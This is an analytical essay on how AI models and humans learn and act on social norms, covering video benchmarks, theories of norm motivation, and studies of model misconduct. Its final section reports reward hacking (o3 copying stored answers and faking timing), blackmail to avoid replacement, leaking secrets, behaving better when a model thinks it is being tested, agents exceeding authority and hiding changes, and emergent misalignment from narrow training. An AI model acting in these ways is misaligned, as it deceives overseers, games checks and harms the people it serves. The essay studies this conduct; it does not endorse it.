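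### How EgoNormia works

Testing the perception claim requires the model to work from the scene itself. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) is such a test, with 1,853 questions based on 1,077 clips of everyday life filmed with wearable cameras. Each question asks what the camera wearer should do next and offers four actions and "none of the above". The model also picks the best justification and separately marks every sensible action.

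Rezaei's group produced the wrong answers by having GPT-4o change the situation and say what would be appropriate in the changed version. Their instructions to the model use the example of a person walking a dog. The person should keep the dog on a leash beside a road, coax it to a shelter if it is a stray, carry it over mud if it is tiny, and let it lead if it is a guide dog. Each action is appropriate in one of these situations, and only the scene shows which situation applies. The researchers then removed questions that models could answer without the video, and kept an answer only if two people agreed on it.

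In one clip, the wearer's hiking partner has a boot stuck in the mud. The wearer could step in and help pull, keep a polite distance and offer encouragement, move to dry ground and let the partner use him as an anchor, or take another route. The annotators chose moving to dry ground. The following table lists invented details of the kind a watcher would need to reach that answer.

| Cue | What a watcher has to notice | What a description might say |
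|---|---|---|
| Distance | A patch of firm ground lies an arm's length from her | There is dry ground within reach of her |
| Gaze | She looks up from the boot at the wearer and keeps looking | She looks to him for help |
| Timing | She has tugged three times and stopped | She can't free herself |

The sentences on the right are short because their writer has already selected and interpreted the relevant cues. Out of everything in view, including the trees and the colour of her rucksack, the writer picked the dry ground, which nearly gives away the answer. The writer also interpreted the direction of her eyes as a request and a pause as a failure. A model that reads all three cues and chooses the dry ground has shown that it can weigh helping against safety, but not that it would have noticed any of the cues itself. With a poorer description, such as "Two people are on a muddy path", even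 a person who knew every norm of hiking could not choose.

Rezaei and colleagues also tested models on text descriptions. Their instructions for writing them require this kind of selection. Each description should cover the wearer's role, the relationship between the people (the most likely one if it isn't clear), any relevant emotions, how formal the setting is and how far the activity has progressed.

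### Scores with and without the video

People chose both the best action and the best justification 92.4 per cent of the time. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 53.9 per cent with the video and 27.8 per cent without it. Always choosing the same option would give a score of up to 25.3 per cent. The table shows the same measure for models that Rezaei's group tested in several conditions.

| Model | Question only | With text description | With video |
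|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 12.2% | 14.7% | 41.7% |
| GPT-4o | 17.7% | 21.0% | 39.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21.2% | 30.7% | 45.3% |
| InternVL 2.5 | 15.3% | 32.7% | 15.1% |
| o3-mini | 15.0% | 41.5% | not tested |

Rezaei and colleagues take the lower scores with text as proof that language cannot fully capture spatial relationships, visible emotion and physical movement, but their figures don't support a conclusion that strong. Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote all the descriptions and gained almost nothing from them, but o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length, scored as well with those descriptions as Gemini 1.5 Flash did with the video. Much of the necessary information must therefore have been in the text. InternVL did twice as well with the text as with the video. The experiment measures how much one fairly weak model put into about 200 words, and a more observant writer might have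 included more.

The gap between models and people is also smaller than it looks. The models got one frame per second and no sound, so they could miss a quick glance between frames and had no access to spoken requests such as "Give me a hand." Keeping only answers that two people had agreed on also raised the human score.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) found in *NoRA* that human reviewers frequently disagreed with EgoNormia's labels, often because the labels gave too little weight to safety and coordination. In a clip of somebody mowing a lawn, the official answer is to rake up the clippings, but Li's annotators thought the person should finish the strip. A model that agreed with the annotators would have been marked wrong.

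Li and colleagues asked 12 models to propose their own actions and support them with visible facts. The models were generally better at reporting relevant facts than at proposing the full range of reasonable actions. In one badminton clip, the camera wearer is holding out the shuttlecock to a nearby player. Qwen3-VL-8B suggested serving it over the net. It had recognised the game but missed that the wearer was offering the shuttlecock to the other player.

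The scores in this test are hard to interpret on their own. Three people each named one action per clip for 30 clips, and their answers matched the reference answers with an average score of 0.257. The models scored between 0.281 and 0.386 on the full set of 190 clips. Because the two sets of clips differed, these results do not show that the models did better than people, but people with ordinary competence can clearly score low on this test.

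### Knowing which person you are

*EgoGapBench* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 543 EgoNormia questions in which somebody other than the camera wearer was doing something. Gemini 3 Flash chose the right action 66.9 per cent of the time. When the researchers replaced "none of the above" with the other person's action, its accuracy fell to 32.4 per cent. Using an action from an unrelated clip instead lowered it only to 62.6 per cent, so an extra option alone does not explain the larger drop. GPT-4o showed the same pattern, falling from 56.7 to 42.4 per cent.

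Some of those choices may not have been mistakes, because doing what others are doing is often right, as when everyone stands for an anthem. Jung and colleagues therefore wrote 1,000 new questions about roles that only one person can fill. In one, the model has to imagine standing behind home plate at a baseball game, where the umpire stands. Qwen3.5 chose to get ready to hit the ball, which the batter in front of it was already doing. GPT-5.4 scored highest of the models, at 66.1 per cent, while the one person who tried a sample of 200 questions scored 94.5 per cent. GPT-5.4 was right 94.3 per cent of the time when the answer was to watch or wait, but only 50.9 per cent when the answer was to do something.

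This matters for norms because many of them depend on roles, like the rule that lets a café's customers drink coffee but not the barista on duty. A model can correctly describe what batters and umpires should do and still act wrongly if it misidentifies its own role. Written scenarios rarely reveal this problem because they usually begin by telling the reader who "you" are.

### Rules in text, cues in the scene

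If models know the norms but have trouble reading scenes, they should do better when they read a description of the same situation. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) found that they do. GPT-4o was right in 98.75 per cent of text cases and 92.5 per cent of image cases, though the test covered only five norms.

After reading the models' reasoning on 100 questions, Rezaei and colleagues instead attributed over 70 per cent of the errors to faulty reasoning about norms and under a quarter to perception. But they define perception narrowly, as things like recognising objects. Working from a description, o3-mini thought women who needed help with a couch were enjoying themselves. A person who made that mistake in the room would have seen the couch but misread the situation, and someone who misreads a situation will apply the wrong norm even if they know the right one.

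Two attempts to help the models improved their performance, but neither shows why the help worked. When Rezaei's group gave GPT-4o the five most similar clips with their norms, its score rose from 39.8 to 49.2 per cent, while randomly chosen clips raised it only to 41.3. The similar clips may have supplied missing norms, or just shown what this test's annotators tend to prefer. *NormAct* (2026) reports that models planning actions from a first-person view often miss unstated norms, and that a cue about the context from a second model helps. The planner could already see the scene, so the cue must have pointed out something it had overlooked or failed to use. But the second model was trained to describe the scene and state the norm together, so we can't tell which part of the cue helped.

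An experiment could separate them by starting with a bare text description of the hiker in the mud and adding one cue at a time. If a model that had failed on the video chose the dry ground once the text mentioned where she was looking, it already had the norm but had failed to detect her gaze in the video. If it still chose wrongly with every cue spelled out, it lacked the norm or gave it too low a priority. *NormViz* (2026) uses a related design with contrasting pairs of images, which people from 16 countries checked. A model that gets only one image in a pair right may be relying on a superficial feature.

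Present evidence suggests that text conveys most of the rules, the reasons for them and the words for what matters in a situation. Strimling's group suspected that a lack of bodily experience caused some of the models' errors about churches and cinemas, but little of this evidence shows that norm concepts require such experience. Text gives little practice at finding the features that matter in a crowded scene, judging how strongly each is present and working out who should act next. The perception claim is therefore largely right, though this practice requires a camera and a microphone more than a body.

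A mechanism nativist could point out that Sripada and Stich's acquisition mechanism must first detect cues such as the glare, and that models still do this badly after enormous amounts of training. But as with the child-scale models, the weakness extends beyond norms, since a system that confuses itself with the batter would also be bad at catching a ball. Heyes's starter kit could also explain why a child watches faces so readily. To support the nativist's case, a model would have to read gaze, distance and timing as well as a child does and still fail to detect when it has given offence.

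## Whether knowing a norm supplies a motive to follow it

Knowing what a group's norms are doesn't supply a motive to follow them. An anthropologist who has spent years with the Semai can explain which insults they forbid without feeling any need to obey the rule once she is home. Philosophers have argued more about a harder case, in which a person makes the moral judgment herself and still doesn't care.

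### The amoralist

Suppose Dana finds a wallet with cash and an address in it. She says that keeping it would be wrong, and she is neither joking nor confused. Then she keeps it without reluctance. Philosophers call such a person an amoralist. She differs from a thief who feels bad about stealing but needs money for rent, because he has a motive to be honest and a stronger one to steal.

Internalists hold that judging an act wrong brings with it at least some motive not to do it. They think Dana hasn't made that judgment and means only that other people call the act wrong, much as the anthropologist might. Externalists accept that Dana has made the judgment. They think the motive comes from something else, such as a desire to be good, which most people have and Dana lacks. Some internalists make the weaker claim that a moral judgment motivates anyone who is thinking rationally, so someone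 like Dana could exist but would be irrational.

No experiment alone could settle whether knowing a norm supplies a motive to follow it, because an internalist can always deny that an unmoved person has made a real judgment. But experiments can investigate what turns a learned norm into a motive, and whether that process can fail even when the norm has been learned. The answer affects how much language models can show about people. A generic learner that masters the content of norms has acquired much of norm competence if the motive comes with the learning. But if the motive has a separate source, we could learn nothing about where people get it from even perfect scores on tests of norm knowledge.

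### A motive that comes with the rule

Sripada and Stich think that people inherit a motive specific to norms, and that norms have, in a phrase Heyes quotes, a "unique kind of subjective authority". In their model, the same stored rule motivates a person both to follow it and to punish people who break it. The motive to punish works through anger, contempt and disgust, and they don't claim that any of these emotions is specific to norms. The part specific to norms seems to be the link between a stored rule and these emotions.

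Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* uses this kind of model to explain what internalising a norm means. A person has internalised a rule once it is represented in her norm system, which works automatically and partly independently of conscious deliberation. An anthropologist may believe that the Semai forbid insults, but that belief is stored outside her norm system, so it doesn't by itself motivate her to follow the rule. A Semai child has the rule inside the system and feels bound by it.

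Dana would then have learned that people condemn keeping wallets, without the rule ever entering her norm system. The account therefore allows for amoralists, but it is hard to test if the only sign that a rule has entered the system is that it motivates the person to follow it.

If the same stored rule motivates people both to comply and to punish, experiences that strengthen compliance should usually strengthen punishment too. Heyes cites research on people who had lived or played under institutions that effectively punished a failure to give. They gave more in economic games, but they were no more likely to punish players who didn't give. She thinks ordinary reward learning explains this, because it changes the rewarded behaviour but not people's beliefs about giving. The result counts against a single source for both motives, but it isn't decisive, since people who are used to an institution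 punishing others may leave punishment to the institution.

### The child who stands up

Heyes agrees that people sometimes follow norms for their own sake, but she thinks they can learn to do so. Her example is a child in Victorian society who has to stand whenever an adult enters the room. At first the child stands because of rewards and punishments from adults. After many repetitions, standing becomes a reflex, and the child would find it hard to stay seated even if told to. A habit like this can keep people following a norm without any motive to do so.

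Heyes explains how the child could come to want to stand by appealing to conditioned reinforcement, in which something neutral becomes rewarding because it has repeatedly accompanied a reward. When the child gets up, she feels her body move and sees the room from a new height as an adult smiles at her. Eventually, standing up when an adult arrives feels pleasant in itself, and she does it because she enjoys it, no longer expecting a smile.

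A simple learning rule, which is not part of Heyes's paper, shows what this explanation commits her to. Let V be how rewarding the feeling of standing is, and r the reward that follows. On each occasion, V moves a fraction α of the way towards r:

V ← V + α(r − V)

If α is 0.1 and a smile is worth 1, V rises from 0 to about 0.88 over 20 occasions. If the adults then stop smiling, V falls to about 0.11 over the next 20. If they smile one time in four, V settles at around 0.25. So occasional approval can maintain the motive, but without any approval it should fade. People who move to a place where nobody rewards them for following an old norm should gradually stop enjoying it. If somebody still stands up for visitors after forty years among people who find it odd, that would be hard for this simple version to explain, unless the behaviour had become a habit or she had another reason for it.

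Prohibitions are also difficult to explain in this way. Leaving a sister's diary shut doesn't feel like anything in particular, and nobody smiles at a child for not reading it. Heyes uses emotions to explain these cases. A child who breaks a rule may at first feel only uneasy, but as she learns what other people expect, she comes to interpret the feeling as guilt or shame. Heyes describes these emotions as forms of self-punishment, which make compliance less dependent on enforcement by others. On her view, children learn from other people both what the norms are and how to feel about them.

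Some of her evidence comes from brain studies. Adults rated faces or pieces of music and then found out whether other people agreed. Agreement activated the brain's reward system, and disagreement activated areas that process punishment. In another study, people relied on the same dopamine-based mechanisms to learn which option a group preferred and which of two boxes earned points.

These results show that agreement with others works as a reward, as Heyes's account requires, but Sripada and Stich could accept that too. An inherited norm mechanism would presumably have to motivate people through the brain's general reward system. Heyes's account also requires something inherited, because a smile must be rewarding before it can make standing up rewarding. Her starter kit therefore includes an appetite for social rewards.

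### Doing what a person like me does

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, try to explain normative behaviour without treating reward as basic. They model an adult as having something like a trained language model in her brain, and she acts by completing a pattern. Her brain organises information as if she had asked herself "what does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?", and she does whatever the answer is.

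In one of their examples, Alice sees an apple and a banana. She remembers that she is hungry and likes apples, so the likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save the apple for him, she will probably eat the banana. A memory that eating apples is forbidden would make her less likely to eat one in many other situations too. The model never calculates how much she would enjoy each fruit.

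Leibo and colleagues explain sanctions in the same way. In their theory, a frown is information that changes which action is more probable, whereas the rational-choice theories they oppose treat it as a penalty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dinner guest is 60 per cent likely to start eating at once and 40 per cent likely to wait. After she sees someone frown at another guest for starting, she might be 20 per cent likely to start and 80 per cent likely to wait. The frown can have this effect without hurting her or being aimed at her. The theory offers a natural explanation of why gossip teaches norms even when the person it is about never hears it.

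Leibo and colleagues accept that incentives affect behaviour, but argue that pattern completion can also explain those effects, and more simply, because it doesn't require a theorist to specify in advance what people want. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), an earlier version of the theory, likens reward functions to Ptolemy's epicycles, the extra circles that ancient astronomers used to make their model of the planets fit observations.

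Some of the better evidence for this view comes from a study of expert bow makers among the Hadza, who get most of their meat by hunting. The experts didn't know about some of the trade-offs in designing a bow, and most participants justified their choices with remarks such as "it is the Hadza way". They don't seem to have been working out which design would benefit them most. But they may have learned the design because their elders praised them for it, so the study doesn't rule out a role for reward.

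In the apple example, the word "hungry" makes eating more likely because the network has learned from text that hungry people eat. But a newborn feeds when she is hungry before she has learned anything about what people do. Hunger affects her directly, and it is at least plausible that shame affects adults directly too. Leibo and colleagues avoid the question by starting with adults who already have a culture, which they say leaves them agnostic about nature and nurture. Their theory could therefore describe accurately how adults usually behave without explaining where the motive originally comes from.

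The claim to greater simplicity is also doubtful. The 2024 version argues that a strong enough network can capture every prediction of reward theories. But a theory that can fit any behaviour, given suitable memories, makes predictions only once someone specifies those memories, just as an economist has to specify preferences.

The theory explains Dana rather well. When someone asks her whether keeping the wallet is wrong, she gives the answer people in her culture give. When she decides what to do, her idea of what kind of person she is also influences her, and she may see herself as someone who keeps what she finds. Her judgment and her action therefore complete different patterns, so they can conflict.

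### Wanting to imitate

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of possible future brain-like AI, argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that pretrained language models imitate people in a way that has no close counterpart in humans. His view conflicts with Leibo and colleagues' theory. When the next letter in a training text is "a", training makes the model more likely to output "a" in that context, so the observed text turns directly into behaviour. When a person listens to someone talk, her brain predicts sounds, but to talk she has to send commands to her mouth. Byrnes sees no straightforward way to translate the predicted sounds into those commands.

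Byrnes says humans imitate each other because they want to, consciously or not. You become more likely to try skateboarding if someone you admire takes it up, and less likely if someone you despise does. He traces these wants to rewards in the brain, some of which are innate.

Byrnes also asks us to imagine someone with no innate social drives who sees a man called Ahmed queuing. The observer learns what Ahmed wants, that people who queue here get ice cream after a few minutes, and that nobody minds. None of this makes the observer want to queue unless he already wants ice cream. Understanding Ahmed's mind doesn't change that, since hunters and soldiers also think about what their targets are thinking. Byrnes says most people react differently because they are intrinsically motivated to fit in and follow norms. They can't watch Ahmed without some feeling about whether queuing there is cool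 or embarrassing.

Leibo and colleagues have a partial answer to the point about imitation. They draw on active inference, a theory in which the brain treats its own movements as something to predict. For example, a person who hears an unexpected noise predicts that she will turn her head, and the prediction becomes the movement. This would explain how prediction leads to action. Leibo and colleagues could also say that people don't copy those they despise because "a person such as I" doesn't behave like them. But this doesn't explain why anyone admires one skateboarder and despises another, which Byrnes's drives are at least meant to explain.

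Byrnes's position in the nativism dispute isn't obvious. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* divides the brain into two parts. A "Learning Subsystem", which includes the cortex, starts with random settings and learns during life. A "Steering Subsystem", which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains genetically specified drives, some of which underlie compassion, friendship, spite and the sense of fairness. This inheritance is richer than Heyes's starter kit, but it doesn't include a mechanism for inferring rules.

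An inherited motive to follow norms sounds like Sripada and Stich's view, but whether it matches depends on what the motive responds to. If people mainly want approval from those they like and admire, they will follow whatever norms earn it, and the drive isn't specific to norms. A desire for approval explains compliance more easily than it explains punishment. Punishing a rule-breaker wins approval only where people already admire those who punish, so something else would have had to start the practice.

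The four accounts are partly compatible. *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms* notes that researchers have proposed several mechanisms, including reinforcement learning, reducing prediction errors, shared intentions and specialised adaptations, and different norms may depend on different ones. The same woman might queue out of habit, return a wallet to avoid guilt, and wear black to a funeral because that is what people like her do.

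The disagreement that matters most for interpreting the evidence from language models is between Byrnes and Leibo's group. If Leibo's group is right, a model that continues a story with considerate behaviour is doing roughly what a considerate person does. But if Byrnes is right, the model could produce that text without wanting anything, so the text is almost no evidence of how people come to care.

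### Whether a motive needs a body

Heyes's account gives some support to the stakes claim, that only a creature with a body will care about norms. The child learns to enjoy standing only because she already cares about smiles and attention, and conditioned reinforcement could not begin in a learner who cared about nothing. Byrnes's list of innate drives likewise includes avoiding pain and eating when hungry. In Leibo and colleagues' theory, by contrast, an actor can behave appropriately without a body, because it needs only a context and a network to complete it.

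The claim is more plausible about how people acquire the motive than about how they keep it. A dying woman may insist on repaying a small debt even though her creditor will never be able to punish her. Her body may have helped her learn to keep promises decades ago, but she isn't considering a threat to it now.

It is hard to see why the learner needs a body in particular, even at the start. Heyes's explanation requires something that is already rewarding and that other people can give or withhold. Engineers can give a program a numerical reward for approval and train it to seek whatever has been associated with approval in the past. Anyone who denies that such a program really cares about anything needs a theory of what caring is, and the program's lack of a body doesn't provide one. Still, it seems right that learning facts about sanctions won't produce a motive in a learner that is indifferent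 to all of them. This is true even of a learner with a body, since what the man who watches Ahmed learns about the queue gives him no motive unless he wants ice cream.

### Psychopathy and brain damage

A real amoralist would sincerely judge that an act was wrong but have no motive to avoid it. It is hard to establish that an actual person is like this. People often do wrong with some reluctance, so bad behaviour doesn't prove that the motive is missing. It is also hard to tell from someone's answers whether their moral judgments are sincere, because a prisoner hoping for parole, for example, may say what he thinks the psychologist wants to hear.

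Psychopaths are the usual candidates for people who know a norm but have no motive to follow it. Byrnes thinks the way he imagines watching Ahmed overlaps with how a callous sociopath sees the world. He also says psychologists who tried to teach psychopaths to care about other people's welfare only made them better at faking empathy. If that is right, the teaching improved their knowledge without changing their motives, as an externalist would expect.

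Heyes, however, describes psychopathy as a developmental disorder that interferes with moral judgment and increases the risk of antisocial behaviour. If psychopaths' judgment is impaired too, they aren't examples of people who know what is wrong but don't care. Researchers disagree about how much psychopathy affects moral judgment, so it is a poor basis for firm conclusions about whether people can judge an act wrong without being motivated to avoid it.

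Heyes also cites evidence that psychopaths have a general learning impairment. This counts against explaining psychopathy as a fault in a norm-specific motive, because such a fault should leave other learning intact. It fits her own account more easily, since a child who learned poorly from rewards and punishments would be slow to enjoy complying with norms. Byrnes could reply that the missing social drives come first, and that a child who isn't bothered by disapproval has less to learn from. In that case psychopaths should learn normally when the reward is food or money, whereas Heyes's explanation predicts that they would have trouble there too.

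Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the front of the brain, offers a different way to examine the question because it can happen to adults who learned norms in the usual way as children. Neurologists have described patients whose social behaviour deteriorated after such damage although they could still explain how people ought to behave. These patients may seem to have kept their knowledge of norms but lost their motive to follow them.

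Leibo and colleagues' theory suggests another possibility, that someone who can state a norm but doesn't follow it may lack a kind of knowledge. They distinguish explicit norms, which people can state, from implicit norms, such as how far apart to stand in a conversation. A newly learned explicit norm depends on the hippocampus, which stores memories of events, and it affects behaviour only when the person brings it to mind. Implicit norms work automatically, and Leibo and colleagues suggest that the brain may store them in the prefrontal cortex. Damage there could leave a patient able to say that one shouldn't interrupt, but without the implicit knowledge that used to stop him from interrupting. An interview would miss this loss because it tests only what he can put into words, and survey tests of language models have the same limitation.

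These cases make it plausible that people can state norms that no longer guide them, but not that anyone can fully grasp a norm without having any motive to follow it. A simple experiment might show whether the brain-damaged patients have lost the implicit norm or the motive. The researcher could put a card reading "Let other people finish speaking" on the dinner table. If a patient had lost only the implicit norm, the card should help by reminding him of the explicit one. If he had lost the motive, he would read the card, agree with it and keep interrupting.

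## How models act when a norm conflicts with a goal

Researchers can compare a language model's statements about norms with its behavior, as neurologists did with patients who had frontal damage. They can also repeat a situation hundreds of times. To test whether a model complies with a norm, they have to give it a task, and preferably a reason to break the norm.

### Stated values and chosen actions

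The simplest tests compare a model's stated values with its choices. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) tested seven models on 56 values in each of 132 settings, which paired 12 countries with 11 topics such as work and religion. In one task, the model stated whether it agreed with a value such as loyalty or social power. In the other, it chose between two written actions, one expressing the value and one rejecting it.

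Shen and colleagues report a substantial gap, with F1 scores ranging from 0.18 for GPT-3.5-Turbo to 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini. But the answers to the two tasks conflicted in only 14 to 19 per cent of cases. The F1 scores look worse because the models agreed with most values, and the score counted only how well the rarer disagreements matched. Suppose that out of 100 pairs of answers, a model agrees both times in 80, disagrees both times in 5, and contradicts itself in 15. Its F1 score is

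(2 × 5) / (2 × 5 + 15) = 0.4

although 85 of the 100 pairs match.

Some of the conflicts may also come from how the actions were written. In a setting about work in India, a model rejected social power as a value but chose an action in which someone makes decisions for a team, delegates tasks and holds everyone to deadlines, as many considerate managers do. People with relevant cultural backgrounds checked a sample of the actions and rated 88 per cent as correct, which leaves 12 per cent in doubt, nearly as large as the share of conflicts.

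In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), ten models made almost identical choices on 3,000 real-world dilemmas, but those choices only weakly matched the values the models had declared on a questionnaire. The 47 human participants' choices also only weakly matched their declared values, so a weak match is not evidence that models lack something people have.

Picking one of two written options is also barely an action. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) comes a little closer to testing action by having models write dialogue and checking whether it reflects the values in their reasoning. *Lumen-bench* (2026) tests models that can operate software tools. In 8.57 per cent of the 16,822 cases in which a model made a substantive tool call, it took a harmful action while also writing a refusal or an ethical objection. In another 86 per cent, it complied without objecting.

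The models differed widely in how often they objected to a harmful action and took it anyway. Llama 4 Scout did both in 137 of its 272 cases, GPT-4.1 did so in about 1 of 97, and three models, including GPT-5.4, made no substantive calls. Another model assigned the labels, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But when a refusal and a harmful action appear together, the refusal seems to be a learned phrase that doesn't control the action, and someone reading only the text would wrongly conclude that the model followed the norm.

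### Exploiting a scoring flaw

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a sharper conflict between a norm and a goal. METR, which evaluates how well AI systems work on their own, gave models automatically scored programming tasks. Some models got high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, when METR asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast program, o3 wrote code that found the correct answer the scoring system had already stored, returned it, and interfered with the timing so that the program seemed almost infinitely fast.

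METR then asked o3 whether its plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" ten times out of ten. It was probably not just agreeing with an accusation implied by the question, because after exploits on some other tasks, it reliably answered that it had done what the user wanted.

A person absorbed in a puzzle might not think about whether she is cheating until somebody asks her, so a reminder beforehand should help. METR tested reminders on o3 by adding instructions to one task and running each version 20 times. According to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), o3 planned to exploit the scoring in 80 per cent of runs with the original prompt, and in 95 per cent when instructed to use only methods the task's designer had probably intended. With so few runs, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about a third of the time, so the reminder may not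 have made things worse. The reminder clearly didn't solve the problem, though. When the prompt described the task as scientific research with real-world consequences, o3 still planned the exploit in 70 per cent of runs.

METR suggests that a model might treat some tasks as a game in which unconventional solutions are part of the challenge. If so, using an exploit would not break a norm, just as bluffing doesn't in poker. This could explain o3's behavior on the tasks where it defended its exploits, but it's a poor explanation for the tasks where o3 said that the user would not want such exploits.

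How often models cheated depended heavily on opportunity. An early version of o3 exploited the scoring in 0.7 per cent of runs on one large set of tasks, but it did so in every run of one task from another set, where models could see the whole scoring function. People who did METR's tasks had a financial incentive to score well, but METR knows of only one who cheated in a similar way. However, people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and METR occasionally saw them do that.

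### Blackmail in a simulated company

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* put 16 models in the role of Alex, an AI system that monitored a fictional company's email. Alex learned from the emails that an executive called Kyle planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. In the main version, Alex's instructions gave it the goal of serving American interests, which the company was abandoning. The researchers wrote the emails so that blackmail seemed the only way to protect that goal. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed Kyle in 96 of 100 runs, GPT-4.1 in 80 and GPT-4o in 15.

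Some models stated the norm before breaking it. Grok 3 Beta reasoned that using the affair was "risky and unethical" but might be the most effective way to force a delay. This goes further than o3's answers to METR because Grok raised the ethical objection without being asked.

The assigned goal makes the result harder to interpret. A model that blackmails Kyle to serve American interests may be putting the norm that assistants follow instructions above the norm against blackmail. An overzealous employee might do the same for a cause her employer had told her to promote. Anthropic tested this by removing the goal and keeping only the threat of replacement. GPT-4.1 stopped blackmailing altogether, which suggests that its earlier behaviour depended on the goal. Claude Opus 4, however, still blackmailed in 86 per cent of runs.

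The content of the goal also mattered. In a related scenario, the model could leak its company's confidential blueprints to a rival. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 eight different goals, each in conflict with the company's. The model leaked the documents in 84 per cent of runs when its goal was to promote individual autonomy, but in only 2 per cent when its goal was to put ethical principles first.

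Explicit prohibitions reduced misconduct but did not stop it. When Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage or disclose confidential information, blackmail fell from 96 to 37 per cent and leaking from 96 to 75 per cent. This partial effect could reflect a weak motive to follow the rule, like that of a thief who has some motive to be honest but needs money for rent.

With neither a goal conflict nor a threat, no model blackmailed anyone, and the only leak was by Llama 4 Maverick. This is reassuring about ordinary use but is weak evidence about motive, because someone who didn't care about the norm would also have had no reason to blackmail Kyle. To measure how strong a motive is, researchers have to vary how much the model would gain by breaking the norm.

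### Real runs and test runs

Sripada and Stich treat compliance when nobody is likely to detect or punish a violation as a sign of intrinsic motivation, as when a traveller tips at a restaurant she will never visit again. One of Anthropic's experiments comes close to testing models by this standard. It asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment. The model concluded that the situation was real in 21.4 per cent of 500 runs and a test in 64.8 per cent, and it reached no conclusion in the rest. It blackmailed Kyle in 55.1 per cent of the runs it called real and 6.5 per cent of those it called tests.

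Assuming that a test means examiners are watching, Claude Opus 4 followed the norm far more often when it expected to be judged. A traveller who tipped only at restaurants where the staff knew her would show a similar pattern, and we would doubt that she cared about tipping for its own sake.

The resemblance is imperfect, because even in a real office blackmail could hardly go undetected, since Kyle would receive the threat. A test also removes the benefit of blackmail, because no real shutdown is coming, and Claude Opus 4 may have behaved better in the runs it called tests for that reason. But it could equally have behaved worse, because a fictional executive can't be hurt.

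Anthropic also didn't control what the model believed. It sorted the runs by what the model wrote, and warns that such statements may not reflect the process that produced the behaviour. In runs where the model was already likely to blackmail, it may also have been more likely to write that the situation was real. Even in the runs where it wrote this, the blackmail rate was well below the 86 and 96 per cent that Anthropic found without asking the model whether the situation was real, so the question may have changed the model's behaviour as well as revealing its beliefs.

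Role-play could produce the same pattern. Anthropic acknowledges that its prompts put the important facts unusually close together, which may have created a "Chekhov's gun" effect, where the model used the affair because the story had supplied it. If the model was writing Alex's part in a thriller, it might state that the danger was real because Alex would believe so, and then have Alex act as a cornered character would. It would have stepped out of the story in the runs where it called the scenario a test.

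A better experiment would tell every model that the office is real and randomly vary whether anyone records the model's actions. It would also use a violation that the victim might never discover, such as reading a colleague's private folder. If the model opened the folder just as rarely without a record as with one, it would meet Sripada and Stich's criterion much more convincingly.

In a 2026 follow-up, Anthropic reports substantial progress in reducing the behaviour in the original blackmail tests. But those scenarios are now well known, and newer models may have been trained on descriptions of them. A lower rate could mean that the models have a stronger motive to follow the norm or that they recognise the test.

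### Agents that exceed their authority

More recent reports describe agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) going beyond what users had authorised. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) rates such incidents by how far the agent "knowingly" went beyond the user's intended scope, and separately by how deceptive it was. The first rating therefore depends partly on whether the agent recognised the limit, which outsiders have to infer from the record of what it wrote and did.

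An agent that openly exceeds its authority may have misunderstood what it was allowed to do. An agent that hides what it did acts as if somebody would object, which requires some knowledge of what the user would accept. The case studies in Anthropic's follow-up include agents that altered records, hid a change to some code or mislabelled a transcript. These incidents therefore look more like o3's exploits, where the model could identify the limit and crossed it anyway, than like ignorance of norms. They can't show how often agents respect a limit, because incident reports only cover violations.

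### Narrow training and broad misconduct

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that a small amount of further training on one subject could change how a model behaved on others. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reports the same effect in models trained on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. After training on incorrect advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) describes the effect as broad but uneven across questions.

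The misalignment is also easy to reverse. When Wang's group trained the misaligned programming model on about 120 examples of secure code, nearly all of its malicious answers disappeared. Training it on correct health advice worked almost as well. This is good evidence that the model still knew the norms while it was giving malicious answers, because 120 examples of secure code could not have taught it that robbing banks is wrong.

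Wang and colleagues separated GPT-4o's internal activity into components and looked for those that became more active after the bad training. The most influential component was usually active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made an ordinary GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it suppressed the malice in the misaligned versions.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced similar components in four other models to web texts about villains, domination and harmful agency. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) argues that the relevant structure exists before the narrow training begins. On this account, a model learns during pretraining how both decent people and villains behave, and a little further training is enough to change which it plays. This fits Leibo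 and colleagues' idea that people act by asking what a person like them would do. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) leaves open whether a model can shift towards a harmful character while keeping its ability to represent the others, and proposes an experiment to test this.

*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) comes closest to testing whether models still know norms after being trained into breaking them. The researchers trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either insecure code or 800 wrong answers to trivia questions. After the trivia training, the average harmfulness of the models' answers rose from 0.07 to 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. Across 15 versions of the models, from before and after training, the models' ratings of their own harmfulness correlated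 at 0.79 with their measured harmfulness.

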